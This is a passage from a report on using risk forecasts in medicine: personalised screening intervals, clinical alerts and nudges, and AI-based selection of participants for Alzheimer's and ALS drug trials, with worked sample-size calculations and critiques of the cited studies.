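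Software set the individual screening intervals by estimating each person's risk of a positive result from earlier retinal findings, age, years since diagnosis, blood sugar, blood pressure and cholesterol. Its statistical model was built from the records of 11,806 local people. The researchers and a group of patients agreed on a risk limit of 2.5%, and the software compared each person's risk with that limit at every screening. If a person's risk stayed constant over time, the limit would allow a 24-month interval for a yearly risk of up to 1.3% and a 12-month interval for a yearly risk of up to 2.5%. At the start, 82% of the people with individual intervals were in the 24-month group.

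The researchers measured safety mainly by whether people came to their first follow-up screening. They also counted cases of sight-threatening retinopathy found within two years. The software calculated risks for people on annual screening too, so readers can use the table to compare similar patients.

| Risk group and individual interval | Attended, annual screening | Attended, individual interval | Disease found, annual screening | Disease found, individual interval |
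|---|---|---|---|---|
| High, 6 months | 77.3% | 72.3% | 20 of 176 (11.4%) | 17 of 127 (13.4%) |
| Medium, 12 months | 81.7% | 82.2% | 5 of 157 (3.2%) | 7 of 179 (3.9%) |
| Low, 24 months | 85.7% | 85.1% | 10 of 1,709 (0.6%) | 4 of 1,650 (0.2%) |
| **All** | **84.7%** | **83.6%** | **35 of 2,042 (1.7%)** | **28 of 1,956 (1.4%)** |

Attendance was equivalent by the researchers' standard, which allowed a difference of five percentage points. High-risk people were somewhat less likely to attend a given six-monthly screening, but 89.1% attended at least one within a year, compared with 77.3% of similar people on annual screening.

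The evidence on detection is only partly reassuring. The researchers accepted in advance a shortfall of up to 1.5 percentage points, which is nearly all of the 1.7% found with annual screening. The confidence interval for the difference ran from 1.1 points fewer to 0.5 points more, so the individual schedule could have missed well over half of the cases and still met this limit. The low number of cases in the 24-month group makes it unlikely that missed cases harmed many people within two years. But most of that group had only one screening due during the trial, so the results are weak evidence about the effects of screening every two years for a decade.

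People with individual intervals attended 2,008 screenings, 43.2% fewer than the 3,536 attended by people on annual screening. If everyone had kept their first interval and attended every time, the reduction would have been about a third. High-risk people averaged 1.83 screenings in two years, although a six-month schedule allows for four. Some had moved to longer intervals as the software recalculated their risk, but others probably missed visits. The National Health Service saved about £17 per person over the two years.

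In the high-risk group, 13.4% of people developed sight-threatening disease over two years, which implies a hazard of about 7% a year. Keeping the risk between screenings to 2.5% would require screening this group every four months, but the shortest interval available was six months, so the schedule exceeded that limit.

Clinicians could not override the schedule, and screening staff did not know a person's risk, interval or trial group. The trial therefore tested a scheduling rule and provides no evidence about how well clinicians would choose dates using the same forecasts. Patients could decline to take part, and 19% of those invited said they wanted to stay on annual screening or did not want their interval changed. A programme that moved everyone to individual intervals would have to include these people, who might attend less reliably than the volunteers.

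The Liverpool rule would need changes before it could work in an MS clinic. A retinal photograph can show treatable damage before the patient notices anything, and one visit is often enough to find it. An MS patient may notice a relapse and call the clinic before her next appointment, but slow progression takes repeated visits to confirm.

### Risk-based breast screening

WISDOM, a much larger American trial, randomly assigned 28,372 women aged 40 to 74 to annual mammograms or to a schedule based on their risk (Esserman, Fiscalini and colleagues, 2025, *Risk-Based vs Annual Breast Cancer Screening*). Everyone could ignore the schedule, and many did. The risk estimate combined genetic tests with a standard clinical model that includes breast density. It did not use AI to read the mammograms.

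| Risk category | Share of women | Recommended screening |
|---|---|---|
| Highest: five-year risk of at least 6%, or a high-risk gene variant | 2% | Every six months, alternating mammograms and MRI |
| Elevated: top 2.5% for their age | 8% | Mammogram every year |
| Average | 63% | Mammogram every two years |
| Lowest: in their forties, with a five-year risk below 1.3% | 27% | None until age 50 or until their risk rises |

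Over a median of about five years, 21 women in the risk-based group and 31 in the annual group had cancers of stage IIB or higher, meaning that the tumour was large or had spread to lymph nodes. The difference could be due to chance, but the confidence interval ruled out more than about four extra advanced cancers per 100,000 women a year from risk-based screening, far below the researchers' limit of 50.

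However, the two groups' screening differed much less than the researchers had planned. The risk-based group had 8% fewer mammograms, but a rough calculation from the shares in the table suggests it would have had nearly 60% fewer if all the women had followed their schedules. Women in the annual group had only about 47 recorded mammograms per 100 women each year, and those whose schedule called for less screening had more than it recommended. In the early years, 45–60% of women followed their recommendation, and 20–30% did later.

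Women received their recommendations through a website and arranged their own screening, often with advice from doctors who followed other guidelines. Esserman and colleagues write that both the women and their doctors were reluctant to screen less, but the adherence figures do not separate the women's decisions from their doctors'. Women at elevated risk also had more MRI scans than the trial recommended. The risk-based group had slightly more biopsies than the annual group, although the researchers had hoped for fewer.

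When participants don't follow their assigned schedules, the two schedules become more alike in practice, so a trial is more likely to find them equally safe. For this reason, Nancy Baxter and Kelly-Anne Phillips consider the effectiveness of risk-based screening uncertain in an editorial quoted by medwireNews, though they accept that the trial increases confidence in its safety. Results from MyPeBS, a European trial, are expected in 2027.

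Women seem to like the idea of a personal screening schedule more than following one. Of another 18,031 women who joined the study but declined randomisation and picked their own approach, 89% chose risk-based screening. A neurologist who tells a low-risk patient to come back in 14 months might similarly find that she asks for an earlier date, or might offer one without being asked.

AI can also estimate breast cancer risk from a mammogram, though researchers have mostly tested this on past images. RSNA's *AI Tool Identifies Women at High Risk of Interval Breast Cancer* describes a study of 134,217 women whose mammograms had shown no cancer. The UK programme they attended screens women every three years, and 524 of the women in the study developed cancer between screenings. The 20% of women with the highest risk scores from a model called Mirai had 42.4% of these cancers.

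Those figures imply a three-year risk of about 0.8% in the top fifth and 0.4% overall. If risk accumulates at a constant rate, women in the top fifth would reach the overall three-year risk after about 17 months, so the programme could offer them screening twice as often. The study did not change anyone's schedule, so it is unknown whether this would prevent deaths. More frequent screening would also need a lot of capacity, because even one extra scan for the top fifth would mean scanning 440,000 women a year, according to the researchers.

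### Alerts that call for closer monitoring

In hospital, a patient's next check may be due within hours. The CONCERN Early Warning System tracks nurses' behavior, such as whether they check a patient more often than usual, to identify patients who are getting worse. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* describes how the system turns these patterns into an hourly risk score for the whole care team, which decides how to respond.

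Researchers randomly assigned 74 hospital units, with about 60,000 admissions, to use the system or continue as usual. In the 2025 results, 0.55% of patients in units with the system died in hospital, compared with 0.95% in the others, according to NEJM Journal Watch. That is one fewer death for every 250 patients. Patients in units with the system were also about 25% more likely to have an unplanned transfer to intensive care at any given time. CU Anschutz's *Nurses Power AI Model to Improve Care of Hospitalized Patients* presents the extra transfers as timely escalation, which is plausible given the lower death rate.

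This is strong evidence that a forecast can improve outcomes when clinicians are free to ignore it. But CONCERN's main input is nurses' concern, so some of the benefit may come from passing their worries on to doctors. A model that forecasts MS from past clinic records has no comparable source of fresh human judgement.

*Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* (2026) recorded how often hospital clinicians acted on alerts. The software raised alerts for 2,906 of 35,627 patients admitted to general wards. Clinicians could choose whether to review a patient's treatment, and they reassessed or treated 48.4% of the patients with alerts within 24 hours. Of these, 1.06% had a cardiac arrest on the ward, compared with 2.07% of those whom clinicians did not reassess or treat in that time.

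The study cannot show that responding to the alerts halved the number of cardiac arrests, because it did not randomise patients. It grouped them by whether clinicians responded, and clinicians may have had good reasons for passing over some patients, such as a decision to focus on comfort. Timing could also bias the comparison, since a patient whose heart stopped an hour after the alert, before anyone had come, could end up in the group without a response.

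Alerts can also leave monitoring unchanged. *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms* (2025) reports a randomised trial of an AI that looked for weak heart function in hospital patients. About 17% of patients had a heart ultrasound whether or not their doctors had the AI's results, and death rates were similar. This was true even among patients the AI classed as high risk.

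Hospitals can limit how much clinicians override a forecast by letting them add visits but not remove them. *Implementation of machine learning in the clinic* describes SHIELD-RT, a 2019 trial at the Duke Cancer Institute. A model identified patients starting radiotherapy who had more than a 10% risk of needing emergency care or admission. The researchers randomly assigned these patients to the usual weekly check or to a mandatory second check each week, and doctors could add further visits in either group. All the patients compared had high forecasts, so the trial measured the effect of extra visits on high-risk patients, not whether the model chose them better than their doctors would have.

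### Mortality forecasts and conversations about care

Oncologists often put off asking patients with advanced cancer what they want from their remaining care, and many die before the conversation takes place. *Effect of Integrating Machine Learning Mortality Estimates With Behavioral Nudges to Clinicians* (Manz, Parikh and colleagues, 2020) tested whether forecasts could prompt these conversations earlier. The trial involved 78 clinicians and 14,607 patients at nine University of Pennsylvania cancer clinics. In its stepped-wedge design, all the clinics began with usual care and switched to the new system at randomly assigned times.

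Each week, a model estimated the risk of death within 180 days for every patient with an upcoming appointment. The new system had three parts:

1. An email told clinicians how many conversations they had recorded in the past four weeks and how they compared with their colleagues.
2. A linked list named up to six patients due the following week who had the highest risks, all at least 10%.
3. On the morning of each listed patient's appointment, a text message reminded the clinician to consider having the conversation.

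Clinicians recorded serious illness conversations in 3.6% of appointments with high-risk patients before the switch and 15.2% afterwards. The effect lasted for months after the rollout. *Long-term Effect of Machine Learning–Triggered Behavioral Nudges on Serious Illness Conversations* (Manz, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) followed the clinics for 40 weeks and reported rates of 3.4% before and 13.5% after.

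Clinicians could cancel a reminder by ticking a box on the list, or receive it and do nothing. The follow-up study does not report how many reminders clinicians cancelled, but they recorded no conversation in about 86% of appointments with high-risk patients after the switch. They were not necessarily wrong each time, since they may have judged a patient unready, had the conversation without recording it in the right place, or planned to have it at the next visit. About 35% of the patients whom the model classed as high risk had died by the end of the study, so many of the others may have had time for a later conversation.

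The follow-up also reports less cancer treatment at the end of life. Among patients who died, the share who received chemotherapy or a similar drug in their last 14 days fell from 10.4% to 7.5%. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.25, which suggests a very large effect, but the raw figures give about 0.7, so the estimate depends heavily on the statistical adjustment. Hospice use, intensive care and deaths in hospital did not clearly change.

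### What the forecast added

The clinicians in these trials received several things together, only some of which depended on the forecast, and the next trial helps to separate them. Takvorian, Gabriel and colleagues (2024), in *Clinician- and Patient-Directed Communication Strategies for Patients With Cancer*, studied 163 clinicians in the same health system and 4,450 of their patients with a forecast risk of at least 10%. Reminders based on the forecast were routine by then, and every group received them. The researchers tested adding weekly comparisons with colleagues for the clinicians and a short questionnaire to prepare patients for the conversation, both separately and together.

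| Group | Reminders based on forecasts | Comparison with colleagues | Patient questionnaire | Conversations recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, before the switch | No | Yes | No | 3.6% of appointments |
| First trial, after the switch | Yes | Yes | No | 15.2% of appointments |
| Second trial, control | Yes | No | No | 11.2% of patients |
| Second trial, clinicians only | Yes | Yes | No | 11.5% of patients |
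| Second trial, patients only | Yes | No | Yes | 11.5% of patients |
| Second trial, both | Yes | Yes | Yes | 14.1% of patients |

The second trial tested what comparisons with colleagues add when clinicians already have reminders, so it does not show that prompting clinicians has no effect. The comparisons alone had no measurable effect beyond that of the reminders. The two additions together may have helped a little, but the result only just reached statistical significance.

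The first trial supports the same conclusion. For about a year before the switch, clinicians had received emails in a different format comparing them with their colleagues, but they still recorded few conversations. The lists and text messages were the main new elements, so they probably caused most of the increase. Manz and colleagues say their trial cannot separate the effects of each part, but they suspect that sending reminders by default mattered most.

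The forecast's own contribution is harder to determine. Conversations also became more common with patients the model had not classed as high risk, rising from 0.9% to 3.0% of appointments over the 40 weeks, although no list or text message singled out these patients. Clinicians may have got into the habit of thinking about prognosis, which a reminder without any forecast might also have encouraged. None of these trials isolated the forecast's effect. Doing so would require sending the same reminders to two groups of clinicians, but choosing the patients by forecast in one group and by a simple rule, such as all patients with metastatic cancer, in the other.

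Most oncologists in the lung cancer vignette trial already favoured care planning for the hypothetical patients. In a busy clinic, a message on the morning of an appointment reminds them to discuss it with a particular patient that day. Similarly, a neurologist who already plans to reassess a high-risk patient might benefit more from a booked date than from a more precise risk percentage.

Reminders seem to work outside large cancer centres too, although the evidence is weaker. *Advanced Care Planning for Hospitalized Patients Following Clinician Notification of Patient Mortality* describes community hospitals where doctors received messages about patients at high risk of dying within 30 days. These doctors were five times as likely to discuss goals of care before discharge as doctors who received no message about similar patients. The researchers matched the patients rather than randomising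 them, so other differences may explain part of the gap.

Lack of time may limit how much reminders can help. In *Oncologist phenotypes and associations with response to a machine learning-based intervention*, Li, Manz and colleagues (2022) grouped the first trial's 42 oncologists by how they worked. The share of high-risk patients with a recorded conversation rose from 3.1% to 20.7% among specialists who saw about 9 patients a week, and from 2.3% to 7.6% among specialists who saw about 24. The first group contained only five oncologists, however, and workload explains at most part of the difference, because general oncologists with the heaviest workload, about 53 patients a week, improved more than the busier specialists, from 1.9% to 10.7%.

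## Selecting patients for clinical trials

The example patient's neurologist could also offer her a place in a trial of a new drug meant to slow progression. Participants who would have stayed stable on placebo provide little evidence of whether the drug works, so sponsors, usually drug companies, look for people who are likely to get worse. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) calls this enrichment. BioPharm International reports that the agency defines it as the planned use of any patient characteristic to choose people in whom a real drug effect is easier to detect. That definition is broad enough to include a model's risk forecast.

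### Prognostic and predictive enrichment

Prognostic enrichment means choosing participants who are more likely to have the outcome the trial measures, while predictive enrichment means choosing those who are more likely to respond to the treatment. According to Chief Healthcare Executive, the FDA lists a third strategy, reducing variability, for example by excluding people whose symptoms fluctuate a lot between visits.

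Prognostic and predictive enrichment can select different patients. A patient with a 60% risk of progression that the drug would cut by only a tenth is a good choice on prognostic grounds but a poor one on predictive grounds. The reverse is true of a patient with a 15% risk that the drug would cut by four-fifths.

### Event rates and the size of a trial

Let p₁ be the share of the control group who have the outcome and p₂ the share of the treated group. For a trial with 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real, the number of people needed in each arm is about

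n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 7.85 comes from the power and the usual 5% significance level. The table applies the formula to four invented trials.

| Participants | Control arm | Drug arm | Needed per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unselected, drug cuts risk by 30% | 20% | 14% | 611 |
| High-risk, drug cuts risk by 30% | 40% | 28% | 241 |
| High-risk, drug cuts risk by only 15% | 40% | 34% | 1,013 |
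| Unselected, drug cuts risk by 30% in one person in three | 20% | 18% | 6,036 |

Raising the event rate from 20% to 40% cuts the number of patients a trial needs by 61%. The difference between the arms doubles from 6 percentage points to 12, and the sample size formula divides by the square of that difference. But this reduction depends on the drug lowering risk by the same proportion, 30%, in high-risk patients. If it lowered their risk by only 15%, a trial of high-risk patients would need more people than one that didn't select by risk.

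The last row shows why sponsors want predictive enrichment. People who do not respond dilute the average effect. *Targeted Screening for Alzheimer's Disease Clinical Trials Using Data-Driven Disease Progression Models* (Oxtoby, Shand and colleagues, 2022) describes this dilution as a reason that Alzheimer's trials keep failing. If only a third of participants respond, the trial has to be about ten times as large as one in which everyone responds.

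For prognostic enrichment, discrimination matters more than calibration. Models A and B could each pick out the 100 invented MS patients with a severe history, of whom 60 progress, but Model C could not. Calibration still affects how many people a sponsor plans to recruit. A sponsor who believed Model B's 30% forecast for the severe group would recruit 364 people per arm when 117 would be enough. Overestimating risk would be worse, because the trial would be too small to detect the effect.

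The uncertainty of one patient's forecast matters less to a trial's sponsor than to the patient's neurologist. A trial's event rate depends on its participants' average risk, so forecast errors that vary independently from patient to patient mostly cancel out over several hundred people, but errors in the same direction for everyone do not.

### The cost of screening

An enriched trial enrols fewer people, but its staff have to assess the candidates they turn away. Cutting enrolment from 611 to 241 participants per arm reduces the number of people screened only if at least 39% of candidates meet the cut-off. If only 25% did, staff would have to screen 964 people per arm. The next table uses the invented MS patients, with equal numbers in each group and a drug that cuts risk by 30%.

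| Who can enter | Progress without the drug | Enrolled per arm | Screened per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 33% | 315 | 315 |
| Moderate or severe history | 45% | 200 | 300 |
| Severe history only | 60% | 117 | 351 |

Excluding only the mildest third of patients reduces both the number of participants needed per arm and the number of people screened. Admitting only the most severe third reduces each arm by another 83 participants but requires screening 51 more people. This is still worthwhile if following a participant for two years costs much more than a screening visit.

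Birkenbihl, de Jong and colleagues (2023), in *Deep learning-based patient stratification for prognostic enrichment of clinical dementia trials*, estimated the financial effect of this trade-off. They trained a classifier to predict whether people newly diagnosed with Alzheimer's dementia would decline fast or slowly, and it had an AUROC of 0.70 in a separate cohort. They then simulated a trial like the one that tested lecanemab, which enrolled 1,795 of the 5,967 people screened. Admitting only people with a predicted probability of fast decline above 65% raised the share of fast decliners from 63% to 73%. This reduced the number of participants needed by 36.8%, to 1,135. They calculated that the sponsor would have to screen 867 more people but would still save 13% of the cost, or about $11.6 million.

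The figure of 867 looks too low. It equals 48.3% of 1,795, which is the share of patients the classifier excluded multiplied by the size of the original trial. To fill 1,135 places when 51.7% of patients pass the classifier, the sponsor would need 2,195 people who meet all the other criteria. At the original trial's pass rate, the sponsor would have to screen about 7,300 people, 1,330 more than the original trial did, and the saving would fall to about 9%.

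A sponsor could save more by using the forecast early. The classifier uses only cognitive and functional tests, basic personal details and APOE4 status, so staff could run it before they order expensive scans. *Machine learning–enhanced screening funnel for clinical trials in Alzheimer's disease* (Gladstein, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a screening process designed around this idea. Its models combine brain images with demographic, genetic and clinical data to predict who will worsen by more than one point in two years on the Clinical Dementia Rating–Sum of Boxes (CDR-SB), an 18-point scale of thinking and daily function. They achieved an AUROC of 0.836. Candidates predicted to stay stable leave the process before they have an amyloid PET scan, which shows whether the brain contains the protein deposits typical of Alzheimer's.

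Gladstein and colleagues estimate from simulations that the funnel could reduce the number of participants by 55%, the recruitment period by 13 months and the number of amyloid scans by 72%. They did not recruit anyone this way. Much of the reduction in scans would come from running a smaller trial, because 55% fewer participants would need 55% fewer scans if the number of scans per participant stayed the same. A 72% reduction also requires about 38% fewer scans per participant.

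Other projections are in the same range. In *Prediction of Cognitive Decline for Enrichment of Alzheimer's Disease Clinical Trials*, Tam, Laurent, Gauthier and colleagues (2022) calculated that prognostic models could shrink trials by up to 51%. Three of the researchers worked for a company that develops such tools.

The gains may be smaller in prevention trials, where few people decline within the study period. Bayly, Salvati and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating inclusion of continuous multivariable cognitive scores for operational enrichment*, imitated a trial in people who had amyloid in the brain but no symptoms. They trained a model on 113 people and tested it on 161 others, 20% of whom developed impairment within a year. Among those the model flagged, 27% did, but the confidence interval was 20% to 36%, so selecting people with the model may not have raised the rate at all.

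If the 27% figure is right and the drug cuts risk by 30%, the trial would need 419 people per arm instead of 611. But the model flagged only about half the candidates, so staff would have to assess nearly 800 people per arm to find them. The projections also leave out dropout, which could be more common among people at high risk.

Bayly and colleagues report that enrichment reduces the number of participants needed by up to 32% for a treatment effect of 0.10. They describe this effect as an absolute reduction in risk, but the 32% fits only a relative reduction. If a drug lowered everyone's risk by 10 percentage points, enrichment would make the trial larger, with 265 people per arm instead of 196, because outcomes vary more at a 27% risk than at 20%.

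All four teams built or tested their models with data from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI), a long-running research cohort, so their results are not independent. ADNI's volunteers may also differ from the people a sponsor would recruit. In Bayly and colleagues' test group, 154 of the 161 people were white.

### A risk score from the edge of a prediction band

These tools select people by a point estimate. Tassopoulou and colleagues tried using the uncertainty as well, by turning the lower edge of their 90% conformal bands for brain volume into a risk score for people with mild cognitive impairment.

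The usual score is the predicted rate of change in the hippocampus:

predicted rate = (forecast volume − current volume) / time.

The new score puts the lower edge of the band in place of the forecast:

worst-case rate = (lower edge of band − current volume) / time.

Suppose two people each have a hippocampal volume of 6.0 ml and a forecast of 5.8 ml in two years, a loss of 0.1 ml a year. One forecast has an uncertainty band from 5.7 to 5.9 ml and the other from 5.4 to 6.2 ml. At the lower ends of these bands, the worst-case losses are 0.15 and 0.3 ml a year, so the person with the less certain forecast counts as higher risk.

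The team compared the scores in 720 people, of whom 258 later developed Alzheimer's dementia and 462 stayed stable during follow-up. For each score, they chose the cut-off that best separated the two groups. The table gives results for one of their models, with the numbers of people calculated from the reported percentages.

| | Predicted rate | Worst-case rate |
|---|---|---|
| Progressors flagged | 191 of 258 (74.0%) | 236 of 258 (91.5%) |
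| Stable people flagged | 251 of 462 (54%) | 362 of 462 (78%) |
| Share of flagged people who progressed | 43.2% | 39.5% |
| AUROC | 0.608 | 0.526 |

According to the paper's abstract, the new score identifies 17.5% more high-risk people. This figure is the difference in percentage points between 74.0% and 91.5%, and it amounts to 45 more progressors. The score also produced about 111 more false positives.

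Most of the improvement came from flagging more people. The worst-case score flagged 83% of the group, and choosing 83% at random would have found about 83% of the progressors. Its AUROC of 0.526 is close to guessing, and the AUROC fell in all ten model versions the team tested. This is probably because the score moves people with wide uncertainty bands up the ranking whether or not they are declining.

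For a drug that cuts the risk of progression by 30%, a trial in this population would need about 284 people per arm without selection, 213 if patients were selected by their predicted rate, and 245 if they were selected by their worst-case rate. Accounting for uncertainty in this way would therefore make enrichment less effective.

Tassopoulou and colleagues argue that finding as many progressors as possible is often the priority when selecting people for trials. *A highly predictive signature of cognition and brain atrophy for progression to Alzheimer's dementia* (2019) argues instead that screening models should avoid flagging stable people, even if they miss many progressors. In 235 people from a later phase of ADNI, its model identified 47.3% of progressors and wrongly flagged 3.3% of stable people. If a third of candidates were progressors, about 88% of the people the model selected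 would be progressors.

The second approach makes more sense for a trial, since a sponsor can miss half of the progressors and still fill every place. The worst-case score is easier to justify when doctors are deciding whom to monitor or treat early, because a missed progressor may lose the chance of treatment. Even then, a doctor could find more progressors by lowering the cut-off on the predicted rate instead.

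### Limiting the share of wrong inclusions

A 90% band does not limit the share of selected people who turn out to be wrong choices, which was 60% with the worst-case score. *Distribution-Free Selection of Low-Risk Oncology Patients for Survival Beyond a Time Horizon* (Sesia and Svetnik, 2025) describes methods that control this share directly. Its example is a trial of less intensive cancer care, which should admit only low-risk patients. A wrong choice is a patient who has an adverse event within three months, and the protocol allows no more than 10% of participants to have one.

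One of their methods combines conformal prediction with a standard procedure for limiting false discoveries. Leaving out some technical details, it works like this:

1. A model scores the candidates, and a group of held-out patients with known outcomes, by their chance of staying free of the event.
2. For each candidate, the researchers count the held-out patients who had the event despite looking at least as safe. They add one and divide by the number of held-out patients plus one.
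3. They list the candidates from safest to least safe. At each point in the list, they multiply the latest candidate's result from step 2 by the total number of candidates. This estimates how many wrong inclusions the list contains so far.
4. They select the longest list in which the estimated share of wrong inclusions is at most 10%.

Suppose there are 999 held-out patients and 200 candidates. If 30 held-out patients had the event despite looking at least as safe as the 80th candidate, the result for that candidate is (30 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.031. Multiplying this by the 200 candidates gives an estimate of about 6.2 wrong choices among the first 80, or 8%, which is acceptable. If the count for the 100th candidate is 54, the same calculation gives an estimate of 11 wrong choices among the first 100, which is too many. The list therefore ends somewhere between the 80th and 100th candidates.

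Some held-out patients leave the study before three months have passed, so nobody knows whether they had the event. To compensate, the method gives more weight to events in patients who had a high chance of dropping out before the event could be recorded.

This method keeps the share of wrong inclusions to about 10% on average across many groups of candidates, but the share could be higher in a particular trial. Sesia and Svetnik also describe a stricter method, which sets a cut-off using only the held-out patients and makes a true event rate above 10% among selected patients unlikely. In simulations and in the records of real cancer patients, the first method usually selected more people, while the stricter one offered more protection, especially when few people qualified. Sesia and Svetnik do not report any trial that used either method to set its entry criteria.

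A sponsor who wanted progressors could instead limit the share of participants who would stay stable to, say, 40%. The limit would not improve a weak model. If the model could barely tell progressors from stable people, very few candidates, or none, might qualify. The sponsor would at least have a warning before recruitment began, provided that the held-out patients resembled the candidates.

### The AMARANTH reanalysis

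The AMARANTH trial tested lanabecestat, a drug that blocks an enzyme involved in making amyloid, in people with early Alzheimer's disease. The drug reduced amyloid but did not slow cognitive decline, and the trial stopped early. Vaghari, Mohankumar and colleagues (2025) reanalyzed the trial data in *AI-guided patient stratification improves outcomes and efficiency* to see whether the drug had worked for some participants. Four of the seven researchers were at AstraZeneca, which co-developed the drug.

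A model trained on 256 people from ADNI classed each trial participant as likely to progress slowly or rapidly, based on their amyloid level, APOE4 status and grey matter at the start of the trial. The table shows the average worsening in CDR-SB scores over two years, adjusted for other characteristics.

| Forecast at the start | Placebo | Lanabecestat 50 mg |
|---|---|---|
| Slow progression | 2.21 points | 1.03 points |
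| Rapid progression | 2.74 points | 2.86 points |

The paper reports that the 50 mg dose slowed decline by 46% in the slow group, though the adjusted averages in the table imply 53%. The dose had no significant effect in the rapid group.

The analysis has two strengths. The team built the model with data from people outside the trial and used only information from before treatment, so the trial's results could not influence which group each patient went into. The difference between the groups in the drug's effect on CDR-SB was also statistically significant.

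But the researchers chose this analysis after the trial had failed, and CDR-SB was a secondary outcome. On the primary outcome, a cognitive test called ADAS-Cog13, the slow group declined 39% less with the drug, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.37). The 20 mg dose did not slow decline on CDR-SB in either group. Two doses, two groups and two cognitive outcomes make eight possible comparisons. If the drug did nothing and the comparisons were independent, there would be about a one-in-three chance that at least one would look significant.

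The key comparison was also small. Because the trial ended early, few people had two years of data, and the reported statistics imply that the comparison included only about 90 slow progressors. Vaghari and colleagues calculate that a new trial would need 82 slow progressors per arm, compared with 762 people per arm without selection. This assumes that the true effect is as large as the one they found, but effects that stand out among several comparisons tend to be overestimates.

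If the finding is right, prognostic enrichment would have made AMARANTH less likely to show a benefit. Selecting fast decliners, as Birkenbihl and colleagues recommend, would have excluded the slow group and kept the rapid group, whom the drug did not help. The slow group had less amyloid, more grey matter and better cognitive scores at the start, so they were probably at an earlier stage, when reducing amyloid might still help. Most participants were in the rapid group, which could explain why the trial as a whole found no benefit.

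The labels "slow" and "rapid" may be misleading. Among people on placebo, CDR-SB scores did not worsen at clearly different rates in the two groups (p = 0.38), although ADAS-Cog13 scores did. The model may have been better at identifying how advanced the disease was than at predicting how fast it would progress. In that case, the reanalysis is an argument for predictive enrichment, and only a new trial that randomises people within predefined groups could confirm it.

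### Prognostic scores as entry criteria in ALS

Some trials in amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement, already use a survival forecast from the ENCALS model to decide who can enter. *Discussing Personalized Prognosis Empowers Patients with Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis to Regain Control over Their Future* explains that the model combines eight factors, including age, breathing capacity and the delay before diagnosis, and that its developers used data from more than 11,000 patients. Trials use a score from this model called the TRICALS risk profile, and a higher score means a worse prognosis.

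The protocol in *Lithium carbonate in amyotrophic lateral sclerosis patients homozygous for the C-allele* admits people with a score between −6 and −2. They must also have two copies of a particular gene variant, because the trial is meant to confirm that lithium works in this group. It therefore combines prognostic enrichment with predictive enrichment. *An open-label Phase 2a study to assess the safety and tolerability of trimetazidine* used the same range of scores, which includes about 75% of people with ALS.

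This range excludes people with very slow disease, who are unlikely to die or decline much during the trial, and people with very fast disease, who may die before a drug has had time to work. A sponsor who chose only the highest-risk patients would fill the trial with people with very fast disease.

A forecast can also open a trial to more people. *Clinical trials in amyotrophic lateral sclerosis*, a systematic review, cites an earlier finding that conventional entry criteria excluded an average of 60% of patients. According to *Innovating Clinical Trials for Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis*, the 3,424 participants in six trials had a better prognosis than 5,100 patients in a population register. Replacing separate limits on factors such as age or time since first symptoms with one limit on overall risk could admit people who fail one criterion but have a suitable prognosis.

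However, the score captures only part of the disease. *TRICALS risk score augments but cannot replace neurofilament as a prognostic biomarker* (2026) analysed a trial of low-dose interleukin-2 in 220 people with ALS. The score explained only about 13% of the variation in neurofilament, a protein that damaged nerve cells release, and a survival model fitted the data much less well when the score replaced neurofilament. The treatment's effect also varied with the score, so choosing participants by prognosis could change both how many events occur and how well the drug seems to work.

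The published entry rules use the score alone, without an uncertainty interval. A patient who scores −2.1 can enter and one who scores −1.9 cannot, even if the model is too imprecise to distinguish between them. A few mistakes near the cutoff hardly matter to the sponsor because they barely change the event rate, but a mistake could determine whether a patient with few other options has access to an experimental treatment.

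### The FDA's position

The FDA accepts enrichment, and its current guidance, *Enrichment Strategies for Clinical Trials to Support Approval of Human Drugs and Biological Products* (2019), is final. The guidance covers both prognostic and predictive strategies, and its examples include neurology studies.

The FDA has also tried to limit how much enrichment narrows the evidence. Pink Sheet's *Enriched Trials Not Just About Marker-Positive Patients, FDA Says* reported that an earlier draft advised collecting some data from people without the predictive marker, unless clear evidence shows that the drug will not work for them. In December 2025, the FDA issued final guidance, *Enhancing Participation in Clinical Trials*, which recommends ways to enrol a more representative population. The law firm King & Spalding lists caution with enrichment among the points in the FDA's guidance on participation.

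A trial that enrolls only high-risk patients can leave doctors unsure how to treat everyone else. Suppose a drug cuts the risk of progression by 30% in people whose risk is 40%, preventing 12 progressions per 100 people treated. If it cut the risk by the same proportion in people with a 10% risk, it would prevent only three per 100, while its side effects might be just as common. Doctors would also have to assume that the proportion was the same, because the trial enrolled nobody with a risk that low.

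### Who acts on the forecast

The sponsor usually makes the main decision by writing the entry criteria, and investigators at each clinic then check whether a particular person meets them. *The role of sex and gender in the selection of Alzheimer patients for clinical trial pre-screening* describes a memory clinic in Barcelona where the trials unit applies a fixed set of requirements to the patient registry to list candidates, and staff then review each candidate's records. Treating doctors can influence enrolment earlier by deciding whether to mention a trial. In the Netherlands, some ALS doctors already discuss the ENCALS survival forecast with patients soon after diagnosis, so they could also use it to judge who might qualify.

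Software helps recruit people for trials, but mostly by identifying suitable candidates rather than forecasting their outcomes. Langford, Raman and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting Amyloid Burden to Accelerate Recruitment of Secondary Prevention Clinical Trials*, describe a web registry that predicts which volunteers already have amyloid in the brain, not who will decline. *Digital technologies used in clinical trial recruitment and enrollment*, a review, cites a hospital tool that raised enrolment from 0.17 to 0.32 patients per day of screening. The tool gave staff candidates to consider but did not show them a prognosis with its uncertainty.

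Nobody appears to have tested whether showing a forecast's uncertainty changes whom doctors refer or who enrols. The studies of enrichment use past records or simulations, and the ALS trials apply a fixed rule. Researchers could give neurologists the same written cases and trial criteria, randomly vary whether the forecasts include an interval, and record whom the neurologists would refer. They would also need to ask patients, who make the final choice about enrolling.

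If a trial required a two-year risk of at least 25%, the example patient's forecast of 30% would qualify her. But her interval of 17% to 43% includes the cut-off, so a neurologist might not refer her. The sponsor would probably still want her, because the mean of her plausible risks is above 25%. If uncertain forecasts were withheld, a trial that required a forecast would tend to exclude the kinds of people that were rare in the model's training data, and these may be the people the FDA wants sponsors to include.

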